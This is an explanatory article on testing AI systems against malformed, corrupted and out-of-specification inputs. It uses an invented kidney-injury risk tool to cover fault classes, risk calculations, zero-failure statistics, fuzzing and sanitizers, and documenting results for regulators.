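# Testing how AI systems behave on malformed, corrupted and non-conforming inputs, and documenting it for regulators

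## What are malformed, corrupted and non-conforming inputs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take in data from sensors, other computers and people, and some of it is broken, damaged or outside the range the developers planned for. For example, a file transfer may stop halfway, a nurse may type 12 instead of 1.2, or a laboratory may change its units. Testing with malformed, corrupted and non-conforming inputs shows how a system handles such data, in particular whether it returns a wrong answer that looks right. The practice draws on software engineering, where testers have long fed programs invalid data to find faults (fuzzing is the automated version), and on machine learning, where researchers measure how far a model's accuracy falls as its inputs degrade. Regulators, especially those responsible for medical devices, want the results documented.

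### An example tool and its input specification

The example throughout is an invented hospital tool that takes four values and returns a patient's percentage risk of acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function, over the next 48 hours. The review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reports that the condition affects about one in five hospitalised adults. It also cites a real tool of this kind, a deep-learning model that predicted 55.8% of inpatient episodes up to 48 hours ahead.

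Its input specification is the written statement of what it is designed to accept. All the figures in it are invented.

| Field | Type and unit | Accepted range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Whole number, years | 18 to 110 | Admission record |
| Creatinine in blood | Decimal number, mg/dL | 0.2 to 20 | Hospital laboratory, sample under 24 hours old |
| Potassium in blood | Decimal number, mmol/L | 1.5 to 9 | Hospital laboratory, sample under 24 hours old |
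| Urine output | Decimal number, mL per kg of body weight per hour, averaged over 6 hours | 0 to 10 | Nursing chart |

Each record must hold all four fields, filled with bare numbers. The patient must be an adult inpatient who is not on dialysis.

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so a rise is a warning sign. KDIGO (2012), the guideline of the international body Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes, counts a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours as kidney injury. The same rise is 26.5 µmol/L in the other common unit, so the specification has to name one to prevent mix-ups. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which pooled kidney patients' records, found up to six different creatinine units in its data sources. Urine output is open to a similar error, because somebody has to divide the measured volume by the patient's weight before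 the number reaches the tool. The tool has no weight field, so its input doesn't show whether the weight used was wrong.

### The path of one input

Suppose a patient's values are age 71, creatinine 1.4, potassium 4.6 and urine output 0.7. They reach the tool as a string of bytes, which a parser decodes into named values. Preprocessing code then puts the values on a common scale by subtracting each one's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. With an invented average of 1.0 and standard deviation of 0.5, the creatinine becomes (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 0.8. The model uses the four rescaled values to compute a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.22, and the display software shows it as "22% risk" on the ward's screen.

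Inputs can become faulty during delivery. A dropped connection can cut a message off in the middle of a field, and a backed-up queue can deliver yesterday's creatinine result as today's. *AgentCheck* (2026), a test bench for AI agents (language models that call other software), injects similar faults into the data the agent receives, such as an outdated value, two conflicting sources, or an empty result with no error code.

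A parser can lose information even when it works exactly as programmed. Laboratories often record a result that is too low for their equipment to measure as "<3". For troponin, a marker of heart damage, such a result points to a healthy heart. In British hospital data that researchers cleaned for *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability*, an earlier pipeline had turned these troponin entries into NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined value), which left gaps in the data.

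Preprocessing adds arithmetic errors. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* points out that the conversion factor from mmol/L to mg/dL is 18 for glucose but 11.312 for creatinine. Code that applied the glucose factor to creatinine would make every result 59% too high, and most of them would still fall inside the accepted range.

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) give examples for the last two stages in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, drawn from their own detector of AI-generated images, which combines five scores from three models. On Apple computers, a fault in a software library made the model that supplied three of the five scores return NaN for every image. The system computed a verdict from the remaining two scores and presented it as the consensus of five, and the same document received a probability of 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. Another model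 listed its two classes in the opposite order from the rest, so code that read the classes by position reversed its answers.

Faults in the software that runs a language model can cause wrong answers even when the input is undamaged. *Ekka* (2026) covers 70 silent errors in such software, and the most common symptom, at 43.8%, was plausible text with lower scores on standard benchmarks. A tester who gets a wrong answer from a damaged input therefore needs to run the undamaged original too before attributing the error to the damage.

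### Three kinds of bad input

A malformed input breaks the rules of its format. A corrupted input has a valid format, but something has damaged its content. A non-conforming input is any input outside the input specification, even one that is well formed and undamaged.

| | Image | Table | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed | A JPEG file that ends halfway through | The word "pending" in the creatinine field | A clinical note with bytes that its character encoding does not allow |
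| Corrupted | An X-ray with heavy sensor noise | Creatinine of 1.2 typed for 2.1 | "No kidney disease" after the "No" has dropped out |
| Non-conforming, though well formed and undamaged | A child's scan sent to a tool built for adults | A correct creatinine in µmol/L sent to a tool that expects mg/dL | A letter in Portuguese sent to a tool specified for English |

The categories overlap. Every malformed input is also non-conforming, because the specification includes the format. Corrupted inputs may or may not conform. A creatinine of 210 typed for 2.10 fails a range check, but 1.2 typed for 2.1 meets the specification. Errors that meet the specification are common where people copy numbers by hand. In *Self-Monitoring Kidney Function Post Transplantation*, patients measured their own creatinine and entered the result in a web system, and 515 of 3,963 entries (13%) did not match the device's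 reading.

Placeholders are hard to classify because a value that is impossible in one field can be valid in another. The laboratory records behind *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* used "0" for results that were not available. In the kidney tool, a zero for creatinine would fail the range check, but a zero for urine output would pass and indicate that the patient's kidneys had stopped producing urine.

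Real records also tend to contain several errors at once. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks because they typically inject simple faults, such as uniformly missing values, whereas errors in real tables overlap and reduce accuracy without being noticed.

### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

Adversarial inputs differ from the other kinds because someone intends them to mislead the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes adversarial examples as modified samples that stay close to the original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker has chosen. For example, someone could lower a patient's recorded potassium just enough to keep the tool's alert from firing. The record would still be well formed, with every value in range.

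An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which a model was trained, but it may still meet the system's specification. Kew, in *How do I assess model robustness?*, gives the example of images from a different camera of the same brand, which the system should handle even though they differ from the training images. An input can also resemble the training data but fall outside the specification. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They checked a public set of 12,212 training images against the flight conditions specified for the system, and about 64% complied. The other 36% would be in-distribution for a model trained on the whole set, although the specification excludes them.

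Researchers disagree about whether adversarial inputs are out-of-distribution. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) says they are, along with invalid and noisy inputs, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) treats corruption as natural shift and attack as malicious shift. Dario and colleagues classify them as in-distribution inputs that resemble the training data but still produce errors. Both views are defensible, because an adversarial image looks ordinary to a person but did not come from the process that produced the training images. The in-distribution view is more cautious for testers, because it does not depend on the assumption that a filter for unusual data will stop an attack.

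### Integrity failure, performance failure and silence

Bad inputs lead to two broad kinds of failure. In an integrity failure, something alters data, memory or output without authorisation or notice, so the system processes or reports something incorrect. NIST's glossary entry for data integrity covers both accidental and unauthorised alteration or loss, so the "<3" that became NaN counts as an integrity failure. In a performance failure, the system runs, but its answers become less accurate, too slow or unavailable. One kind often causes the other. For example, losing a creatinine value is an integrity failure, and the poorer prediction that follows is a performance failure.

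Either kind can be silent, meaning that the system gives a wrong output with no error, warning or lowered confidence. For example, a patient with badly failing kidneys has a creatinine of 3.96 mg/dL, but a newly connected laboratory reports in mmol/L and sends 0.35. The number is well formed and within the accepted range of 0.2 to 20, so it passes. Preprocessing converts it to −1.3, where the true value would have given 5.9, and the ward's screen shows a low risk. The specification requires mg/dL, but the message contains only the number, so software cannot check the unit.

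If the tool had crashed, a doctor would have seen an empty screen and looked at the laboratory report. A silent failure is usually worse than a crash, mainly because it gives people no reason to turn to their fallback. It also lasts longer. Defects in hospital decision-support software can produce too many alerts or too few, and *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that missing alerts can go undetected for long periods. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment in one large healthcare organisation. In all four, the predicted risks drifted away from the observed ones while the systems kept producing predictions. Missing and late inputs gave early warning, but checks against patients' outcomes lagged because the outcomes took time to reach the records.

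Silent failures are also hard to test for. A crash is obvious, but detecting a wrong number requires a test oracle, a rule for checking it against the right one, and often none is available. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts silent bugs in deep learning libraries into nine categories and finds no general oracle for eight of them.

The ranking does not always hold. If nobody can take over in time, as when an aircraft is seconds from touchdown, a system that stops may do more harm than one that keeps running with slightly wrong output.

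### Four possible responses

Suppose the kidney tool receives a creatinine value of 88. The range check catches it because it is far above the limit of 20, and the designers have to decide what happens next.

The tool can reject the record and show an error instead of a score. This is the safest choice for the output, but it leaves the patient without a prediction. The tool can ask a person to check the value, which takes time and requires someone to be available. It can also correct the input. A creatinine of 88 looks like a result in µmol/L, and dividing it by 88.4 gives a healthy 1.0 mg/dL. But 88 could also be 8.8 mg/dL with a lost decimal point, which is a sign of kidney failure, so a plausible correction can hide an emergency. Finally, the tool can process the value unchanged. This is reasonable when the deviation has little effect, such as a blood sample that is 25 hours old, but reckless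 for a creatinine of 88.

A system can respond differently to different values of the same field. The researchers who cleaned the British hospital data expected creatinine in µmol/L. They converted values below 0.5, which were probably in mmol/L, and discarded values from 0.5 to 20 because they could not tell whether these were errors or results in mg/dL. A normal result in mg/dL falls in that range, so a value they discarded could be routine in a system that expects mg/dL.

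Designers may also decide how a system handles bad input without noticing that they have. The detector of AI-generated images that Singh and colleagues built originally returned 0.0, meaning "certainly real", whenever it could not open a file. Later versions recorded a failed score as missing, but still issued a verdict, with a warning flag, when some of the five scores were missing. With four scores missing and the fifth pointing to a real image, the system put the probability of AI generation at 0.9985. These defects come from a single codebase, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

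### Two meanings of robustness

Developers usually call a system robust if it copes with bad inputs, and the word has two meanings. The older one comes from software engineering and goes back to at least 1990. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glossary Computer System Software Development Terminology* defines robustness as the degree to which software can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Aviation uses nearly the same definition. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites the software standard DO-178C, which requires software to keep operating correctly despite abnormal inputs. Functioning correctly may mean refusing an input. For example, if the specification requires an error message for a blank creatinine field, a tool that shows the message is robust.

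In machine learning, robustness means stable accuracy. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines it as the capacity to keep making reliable predictions under specified changes in the input. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines it as a measure of the difference between E(S), the correctness of a system S, and E(δ(S)), the correctness of the same system with some disturbance to its data or code. Suppose the kidney tool is right for 90% of patients on clean records and for 84% after testers add small random errors to the creatinine values (invented figures). The difference is 6 percentage points, and a smaller difference would mean a more robust model.

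A tool can be robust by one definition and not by the other. Suppose one record in 200 has "pending" in the creatinine field, and the tool fills in the average creatinine and shows a score. Its overall accuracy can fall by at most half a percentage point, so it would be almost perfectly robust by the machine-learning measure. By the software definition, it has failed on every one of those records, because its specification required a number and it gave no error. A second tool might correctly reject all of those records but lose a third of its accuracy when valid values contain a little noise.

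## How is the analysis planned, and how much testing is enough?

Testers first turn the input specification into rules that a program can check. They then list the faults that could occur, state the expected response to each, choose a test oracle, set the acceptance criteria, run the tests and classify the results. They have to set the criteria before they run the tests, because a team that has seen its results can usually find a limit that those results meet.

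### From the specification to a list of faults

Testers can't check a requirement such as "hospital laboratory, sample under 24 hours old" until someone turns it into rules with a yes-or-no answer, for example that the record contains a sample time and that this time is less than 24 hours before the prediction. Writing these rules often exposes gaps. The kidney tool's record holds only four numbers and no sample time, so the tool cannot enforce the 24-hour limit. The developers can add a field for the sample time, or leave the check to the laboratory's system and record the residual risk.

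The next step is to list fault classes. A fault class is a group of faults that should get the same response, such as creatinine values in mmol/L. Testers find them by asking what could go wrong with each field at each stage of the pipeline. Two old techniques from software testing keep the work manageable. Equivalence classes group the inputs that a program should treat alike, so that testers need to try only a few from each group. For example, the kidney tool should respond the same way to every creatinine above 20. Boundary-value testing adds the values on either side of each limit, because programmers easily confuse "less than" with "less than or equal to".

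| Stage | Fault class | Test values | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Message cut off inside the potassium field | "4." for 4.6 | Reject |
| Parsing | Text in the creatinine field | "pending", "<0.2" | Reject and name the field |
| Range check | Creatinine just outside or far outside the limits | 0.19, 20.1, 88 | Ask a person to check |
| Range check | Creatinine exactly on a limit (not a fault, but easy to get wrong) | 0.2, 20 | Process |
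| Preprocessing | Creatinine in mmol/L | 0.35 for 3.96 mg/dL | Ask a person to check |

The tool as specified cannot give the last response, because 0.35 is a valid number and the record has no unit. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use the term "inlier" for a value like this, which an error in data handling has placed inside the permitted region. In their example, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is too high for a take-off model, into 2,000 feet, which is within its range, and the model responds incorrectly. They suggest cross-checking against an independent input, which for the kidney tool could be the patient's previous creatinine.

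Incident logs can identify faults to test that nobody in the team would have thought of. A hospital's own logs are a better source than public ones, which are poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined adverse event reports in MAUDE, a US Food and Drug Administration database, for AI devices that the agency authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate or vague. The reports contained nothing on risks that stem from a model's training and validation data.

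### Oracles, criteria and outcomes

For a fault that the tool should reject, the oracle checks that the tool shows an error message and no score. For a fault that the tool accepts, testers can score a clean record, inject the fault and compare the new score with the original. Suppose the team counts a difference of more than 5 percentage points as wrong. This comparison isolates the effect of the fault, but it does not show whether the clean record's score was right.

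Acceptance criteria should follow from the harm that the user can tolerate. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) uses the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The safety analysis allows the sign detector to miss 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The detector confirms a sign if it detects it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. If the misses were independent, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would reach that limit, so Pai sets the requirement at 10%. A hospital could work backwards in the same way, starting from the number of wrong scores it can tolerate from all bad inputs together (say 1 per 10,000 records, an invented figure) and deriving a limit for each fault class.

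After the run, every result goes into one of six outcome classes.

| Outcome | What the tester observes |
|---|---|
| Rejected | An error message and no score |
| Flagged | A request for a person to check, or a score with a warning |
| Corrected | The tool changes the input, and the score agrees with the oracle |
| Processed correctly | The tool uses the input unchanged, and the score agrees with the oracle |
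| Silent failure | A wrong score with no error or warning |
| Crash | The tool stops or hangs |

A wrong correction without a warning is a silent failure. Testers decide whether the tool has passed by comparing the outcome with the expected response. For example, the tool passes if it rejects "pending", but rejecting a creatinine of exactly 20 is a defect.

### The risk sum

Counts of failures do not show which fault matters most, because some faults are rare in use and others do little damage. The risk sum combines these considerations. For each fault class c, the team multiplies four probabilities, and then it adds up the results for all classes:

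Risk = Σ P(c) × P(accepted given c) × P(wrong output given accepted) × P(harm given wrong output)

Suppose 2 in 1,000 records arrive with creatinine in the wrong unit, the tool accepts 30% of them, and half of those produce a wrong score. Then 0.002 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0003, or 3 wrong outputs in 10,000 records, before including the harm term. The table adds three other classes. All the figures are invented.

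| Fault class | P(c) | Accepted | Wrong if accepted | Wrong outputs per 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine in mmol/L | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Urine output calculated with the wrong weight | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Creatinine from an outdated sample | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 2 |
| "pending" in the creatinine field | 0.005 | 0 | – | 0 |

The total of 9 is above the hospital's limit of 1. Injection tests can measure how often the tool accepts a fault and how often the score is then wrong, but the fault's frequency has to come from records of real use, and the harm term from clinical judgement.

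The harm rate also has to be specific to the error class. A creatinine value in mmol/L passes the range check only if it is at least 0.2, or about 2.3 mg/dL. Healthy patients' values are lower and fail the check, so every unit error that passes comes from a patient whose creatinine is already high. An average harm rate for all patients would therefore probably understate the harm from this class. If 1 in 20 of the wrong scores led to harm, the class would contribute 15 cases per million records.

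The sum counts a record with two faults twice, unless the team treats that combination as a separate class. It also gives a perfect result to a tool that rejects everything, so the plan needs a separate limit on how many usable records the tool may reject.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses a sum of the same form for ordinary inputs. It divides the input space into small cells and weights each cell's failure rate by how often inputs fall into it during use. An example with only two input variables needs 250 × 250 cells. Testing every cell is impossible for images and other data with many dimensions, so *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) ranks the cells by frequency and tests only the most common. This works poorly for bad inputs because they are rare, and a unit error in 2 of 1,000 records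 might never be tested. Fault classes are much coarser than cells, so a team can test all of them, but it has to assume that the same failure rate applies to every record in a class.

### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose the developers add a unit field and make the tool reject anything other than mg/dL. They allow unit errors to cause at most 1 wrong output per 100,000 records. Unit errors occur in 2 of every 1,000 records, so no more than 0.5% of those errors may lead to a wrong output.

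The rule of three gives the number of tests. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. With a true failure rate p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The developers therefore need to run 600 tests with the wrong unit and see no wrong outputs. If they sampled ordinary records instead of injecting the fault, they would need 300,000 tests, because most records would not contain the fault.

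*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The data were still compatible with a rate as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest. Drug regulators use the rule too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the required way to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial participant had, and notes that it also works for subgroups. If 60 of the 600 kidney records come from patients over 85, the upper limit for that group is 5%, ten times the overall figure.

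The trials have to be independent, but test data often are not. Making 600 damaged copies of ten patients' records gives far less information than damaging 600 patients' records once each. Rerunning an identical record adds no information, because a model that no longer learns returns the same answer every time. The images for Pai's sign detector are not independent either, because successive images from one taxiing aircraft resemble each other. Pai accepts the assumption of independence for setting the requirement, but not for verifying that the detector meets it.

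The rule also applies only when there are no failures. Estimating a failure rate above zero takes more data. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the data and requires n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent samples, where ε is the tolerated error in the estimate and δ is the maximum chance of exceeding it. For an error of 1.2 percentage points and a chance of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 26,393 samples. Halving the tolerated error would quadruple that number. Pai describes the result as pessimistic, and methods that assume more about the data need fewer samples.

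When a test of the kidney tool finds no failures, the upper bound of 3/n is suitable for deciding whether a class passes, but a best estimate of the failure rate is suitable for the risk sum. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper bounds in further calculations, in an effort to be conservative, can backfire. Suppose the team has run 600 tests for unit errors and 60 for outdated samples, all without failures. The bounds are 0.5% and 5%, so outdated samples look ten times as likely to cause a wrong score, although the only difference is the number of tests. The team might then spend its money on the wrong repair. Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate that uses all the available information, including what the team knew before testing.

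### Why the rule fails for fuzzing

Suppose a fuzzer sends 3 million mutated messages to the kidney tool's parser and none causes a crash. The rule of three would put the crash rate below 1 in a million, but only for messages like those the fuzzer produces. The hospital's bad messages come from dropped connections, typing errors and changes at the laboratory. The fuzzer may have produced few or none of these, so the crash rate from fuzzing cannot go into the risk sum.

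Testers can estimate how much a fuzzer has left to find. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will take a new path through the program is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, divided by the total number of inputs. In a test of libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library, 63.6 million inputs had produced 447 such paths after 12 hours, which gives an estimate of about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate was 0.8 in a million. Because an undiscovered crash would count as a new path, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. Böhme notes that all such claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

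Even within that limit, the estimates can be badly wrong. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and mutate them further, so the chance of finding an error rises during the run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without this feedback substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested newer estimators on eight programs, using a fuzzer with this feedback. One underestimated the risk by a factor of about 2,600 on average. The paper's own estimator overestimated it by a factor of about 33, which wastes computing time but does not create false confidence.

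*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more sceptical. It argues that fuzzing provides little or no empirical evidence about what remains undiscovered, because testers often cannot tell whether two crashes have the same cause and because a program's outputs are not statistically independent. Counting paths instead of crashes avoids the first problem but not the second. A plan should therefore use the estimators only to decide when to stop a fuzzer.

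### Do abnormal inputs belong in the specification?

The risk sum covers only the fault classes on the list, so an unlisted fault counts as zero. Pai argues that the people who write the requirements are responsible for such gaps. Engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain, and an input specification is the part of it that concerns data. Pai contends that when a model fails on abnormal inputs, the underlying fault is generally an inadequate description of the domain and of how often each input occurs in it. In aviation, a lack of robustness in conventional software already counts as a defect in the requirements. Machine-learning researchers, however, usually treat robustness as separate from accuracy on new data.

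If Pai is right, the specification should cover abnormal and extreme inputs, and the limit on failures has to count failures on those inputs. Pai proposes dividing the tolerable failure rate into one share for robustness failures and another for ordinary errors on unseen inputs. The proposal is untested, and the sign-detector example assumes undamaged images.

Kaakai and colleagues give each part of a system its own domain, so a specification can cover a bad input without requiring the model to make a prediction from it. For example, a creatinine of 88 is outside the domain of the kidney model, which ends at 20, but inside the domain of the range check, which exists to catch such values.

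A rule can cover malformed inputs that nobody has listed. For example, "Reject any creatinine field that is not a number from 0.2 to 20" handles "pending" and any other non-conforming string that a broken system might send. The main objection, that nobody can list unforeseen inputs, is therefore weak for malformed inputs, even though developers often choose machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the operating domain, as Dario and colleagues point out.

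The objection is much stronger for inputs that satisfy every rule but differ in some unrecorded respect. Kaakai and colleagues call these novelty data. Their example is a take-off model that receives only altitude and airspeed. On a warm day, the aircraft is in a different situation at the same altitude and airspeed, and the model gives the wrong response. The kidney tool has a similar gap because the record has no field for muscle mass. Muscles produce creatinine, so a patient with very little muscle can have an ordinary-looking result despite failing kidneys. Kaakai and colleagues accept that software may be unable to detect novelty data during use. If it could, the designers would have included the missing quantity in the domain.

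*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) offers a partial answer by deriving the operating domain from recorded data. This can reveal combinations of values that experts would have left out, but it cannot supply a variable missing from the records, such as muscle mass. The method also excludes neural networks that detect unusual inputs, on the grounds that such a detector would need its own operating domain.

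Pai's argument is therefore convincing as a rule for planning, but following it cannot make a specification complete. Pai also puts too much blame on requirements. For example, if the specification allows for a measurement error of 0.1 mmol/L in potassium, and an error of that size moves the kidney tool's score by 30 points, the model has failed to meet a clear requirement.

A team can at least use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much its list misses. The method suits an incident log better than a fuzzer because the log comes from real use. If a log contains 400 faulty records and 12 types of fault appear in it exactly once, about 12/400, or 3%, of future faulty records will be of a type not yet in the log. The estimate covers only faults that someone noticed, so it is of little use for assessing silent failures.

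### A framework for language-model features

Listing faults is hardest for features built on language models, because users can type anything. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, starts from possible harms instead of inputs. The framework has six risk categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and adversarial use or misuse. Zhou assigns tests for each category to three layers of the software: the filters on inputs and outputs, the code that builds prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application.

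The tests follow the same logic as those for the kidney tool, but with looser oracles. To test for factual errors, experts write questions with reference answers, and a program checks whether the model's answer contains the required facts. When a user asks for out-of-scope advice, such as asking a software product's assistant for a diagnosis, the model is expected to refuse or redirect the user. The team reruns a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. A new model provider might require the full set, and a small edit to a prompt only part of it. There is no category for malformed and corrupted inputs, so a team would have to add tests for cases such as a retrieved document that breaks off halfway.

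The evidence for the framework is thin. Zhou derived it from published research and from experience with one assistant, which answers questions about a clinical research platform. Zhou's examples of failures include answers that mixed an old workflow with the current one. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations or uses, so its effect on defects and incidents is unknown. The framework also prescribes no metrics or thresholds, so each team has to set its own acceptance criteria.

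## How does fuzzing find faults in the software around a model?

A list of fault classes covers only the faults someone has thought of. Fuzzing complements it by generating inputs that nobody would write by hand. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) traces the idea to a stormy night when noise on a phone line added stray characters to one researcher's commands and ordinary programs crashed. The team wrote a generator of random characters, called fuzz, and fed its output to 88 standard programs, including editors and compilers, on several versions of the UNIX operating system. Depending on the version, 24.5% to 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. The team did not check whether the other programs' output was correct. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) repeated the test, and many programs still crashed.

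### The coverage-guided loop

The original fuzz program was blind, meaning that the result of one input did not affect the next. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the program each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach new parts. LLVM's manual for *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer for C and C++ code, describes this process.

The developer writes a fuzz target, a short function that passes an array of bytes to the code under test. For the kidney tool, the target would call the parser. The tester then supplies seed inputs, such as the record "71,1.4,4.6,0.7", ideally a varied mix of valid and invalid ones. The fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it at random (changing, inserting or deleting bytes, or splicing two inputs together) and runs the target on the result. Counters added by the compiler record which code ran.

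Suppose one mutation turns 1.4 into 1.4e4, and this is the first input to reach the parser's code for scientific notation. The fuzzer adds it to the corpus, the collection of inputs that it mutates further. A later mutation might produce 1.4e999, which is too large for the computer to store as an ordinary decimal number. In outline, the whole procedure is:

```
corpus = seed inputs
until the time limit:
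    x = random mutation of an input from corpus
    run the target on x and record which code ran
    if the target crashed, hung or set off a sanitizer:
        save x in failures
    else if x reached new code:
        add x to corpus
group the failures by cause
for each group:
    shorten one failing input for as long as it still fails
```

The manual's toy example shows how much the feedback helps. The target crashes only if the input begins with "HI!". Three random bytes have a 1 in 256³ chance of matching, or about 1 in 17 million. But the fuzzer can keep the first input that starts with "H", because that input gets past the first comparison, and then search for the "I" and the "!" in turn. In the manual's run, the crash came soon after input number 1,832.

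One fault can produce hundreds of failing inputs, so triage tools compare stack traces, the lists of functions that were active at each crash, and group those that match. In *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks*, Yegorov, Kobrin and colleagues (2024) reduced 345 crashes to 2 distinct faults in one campaign and 190 crashes to 1 in another. The last step is to shorten the failing input by removing everything that isn't needed to trigger the fault. A 4,000-byte message may shrink to a few characters, which help the developer find the fault and can be rerun as a small test after the repair.

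### Getting past the parser

Most random byte strings fail a parser's first checks, so the code behind those checks never runs. Checksums are the hardest to get past. Each chunk of a PNG image has a 32-bit checksum calculated from its content. If a mutation changes the content but not the checksum, the decoder rejects the chunk, and a random guess at the new checksum has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of being right. LLVM recommends compiling a separate version of the program for fuzzing, with such checks switched off. Testers then have to confirm each fault in the normal version, because the checksum test might reject the input there. To get past simpler checks, they can give the fuzzer a dictionary of the format's keywords.

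Grammar-based fuzzing avoids the problem by generating inputs from the rules of the format. A grammar for the kidney record would define the record as four numbers separated by commas, and a number as digits with an optional decimal point. The fuzzer can follow these rules and still produce a creatinine value with 300 digits. Structure-aware fuzzing instead decodes an existing input into fields, mutates the fields and encodes them again with correct lengths and checksums.

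Both methods reach deeper code, but inputs that always follow the format cannot test what happens when a message breaks off halfway. A fuzzing campaign that covers malformed inputs therefore needs raw bytes to test the parser and structured inputs to test the code behind it.

### What sanitizers add

A memory error doesn't always cause a crash. Suppose the kidney tool's parser is written in C++ and reads four values from a record that holds only three. It will use whatever comes next in memory as the fourth value. If that is the previous patient's urine output, the tool will show a plausible score instead of crashing.

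Sanitizers are checks that the compiler builds into a test version of the program, and they report the faulty operation itself. AddressSanitizer detects reads and writes outside the memory the program has reserved, such as buffer overflows. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects operations whose result the programming language does not define, such as using misaligned or null pointers. Google's *What can Atheris do?* notes that these tools catch corruption when it happens "rather than far later".

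The difference is large on graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, tested the basic operations of PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, three libraries for building neural networks. They wrote 45 rules by hand that describe valid settings for these operations. For a convolution, which slides a small filter over an image, one rule gives the output size:

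output = (input + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter size − 1) − 1) / stride + 1

An input size of 128 with padding 1, dilation 1, filter size 5 and stride 1 gives an output size of 126. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, then produced many valid but unusual combinations of these values. The campaign found 13 previously unknown bugs. Five, all in PyTorch, corrupted memory or read the wrong part of it without an error message, and only NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer revealed them. These are integrity failures that a fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed.

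Not every such bug matters to every product. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a call to PyTorch specifies an output more than 67 million elements wide. A model with fixed settings would never make that call, but systems that derive sizes from an uploaded file are more exposed. Sanitizers check how a program handles memory and arithmetic but not what the data mean, so they would miss a creatinine of 0.35 in the wrong unit.

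### Fuzzing native code

Machine-learning software is largely written in Python, but the underlying libraries do their intensive computation in C and C++, or "native" code, where memory errors are most common. The main fuzzers for native code are AFL, its successor AFL++, and libFuzzer. They work best when the source code is available, because the compiler can then add coverage counters. An older edition of LLVM's *libFuzzer* manual explains that libFuzzer runs every test inside a single process, which can be much faster than AFL's approach but is more fragile. LibFuzzer's original developers have moved to another project, and it now receives little beyond bug fixes. This matters little to teams that already use it, because the same fuzz target also works with AFL.

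Yegorov and colleagues used such tools on both main libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch. In TensorFlow, they found an error in the code that decodes WAV audio files. PyTorch had no fuzz targets, so they wrote some for functions such as loading a saved model. They found many errors in PyTorch, in its image and video package torchvision, and in the outside libraries that both depend on.

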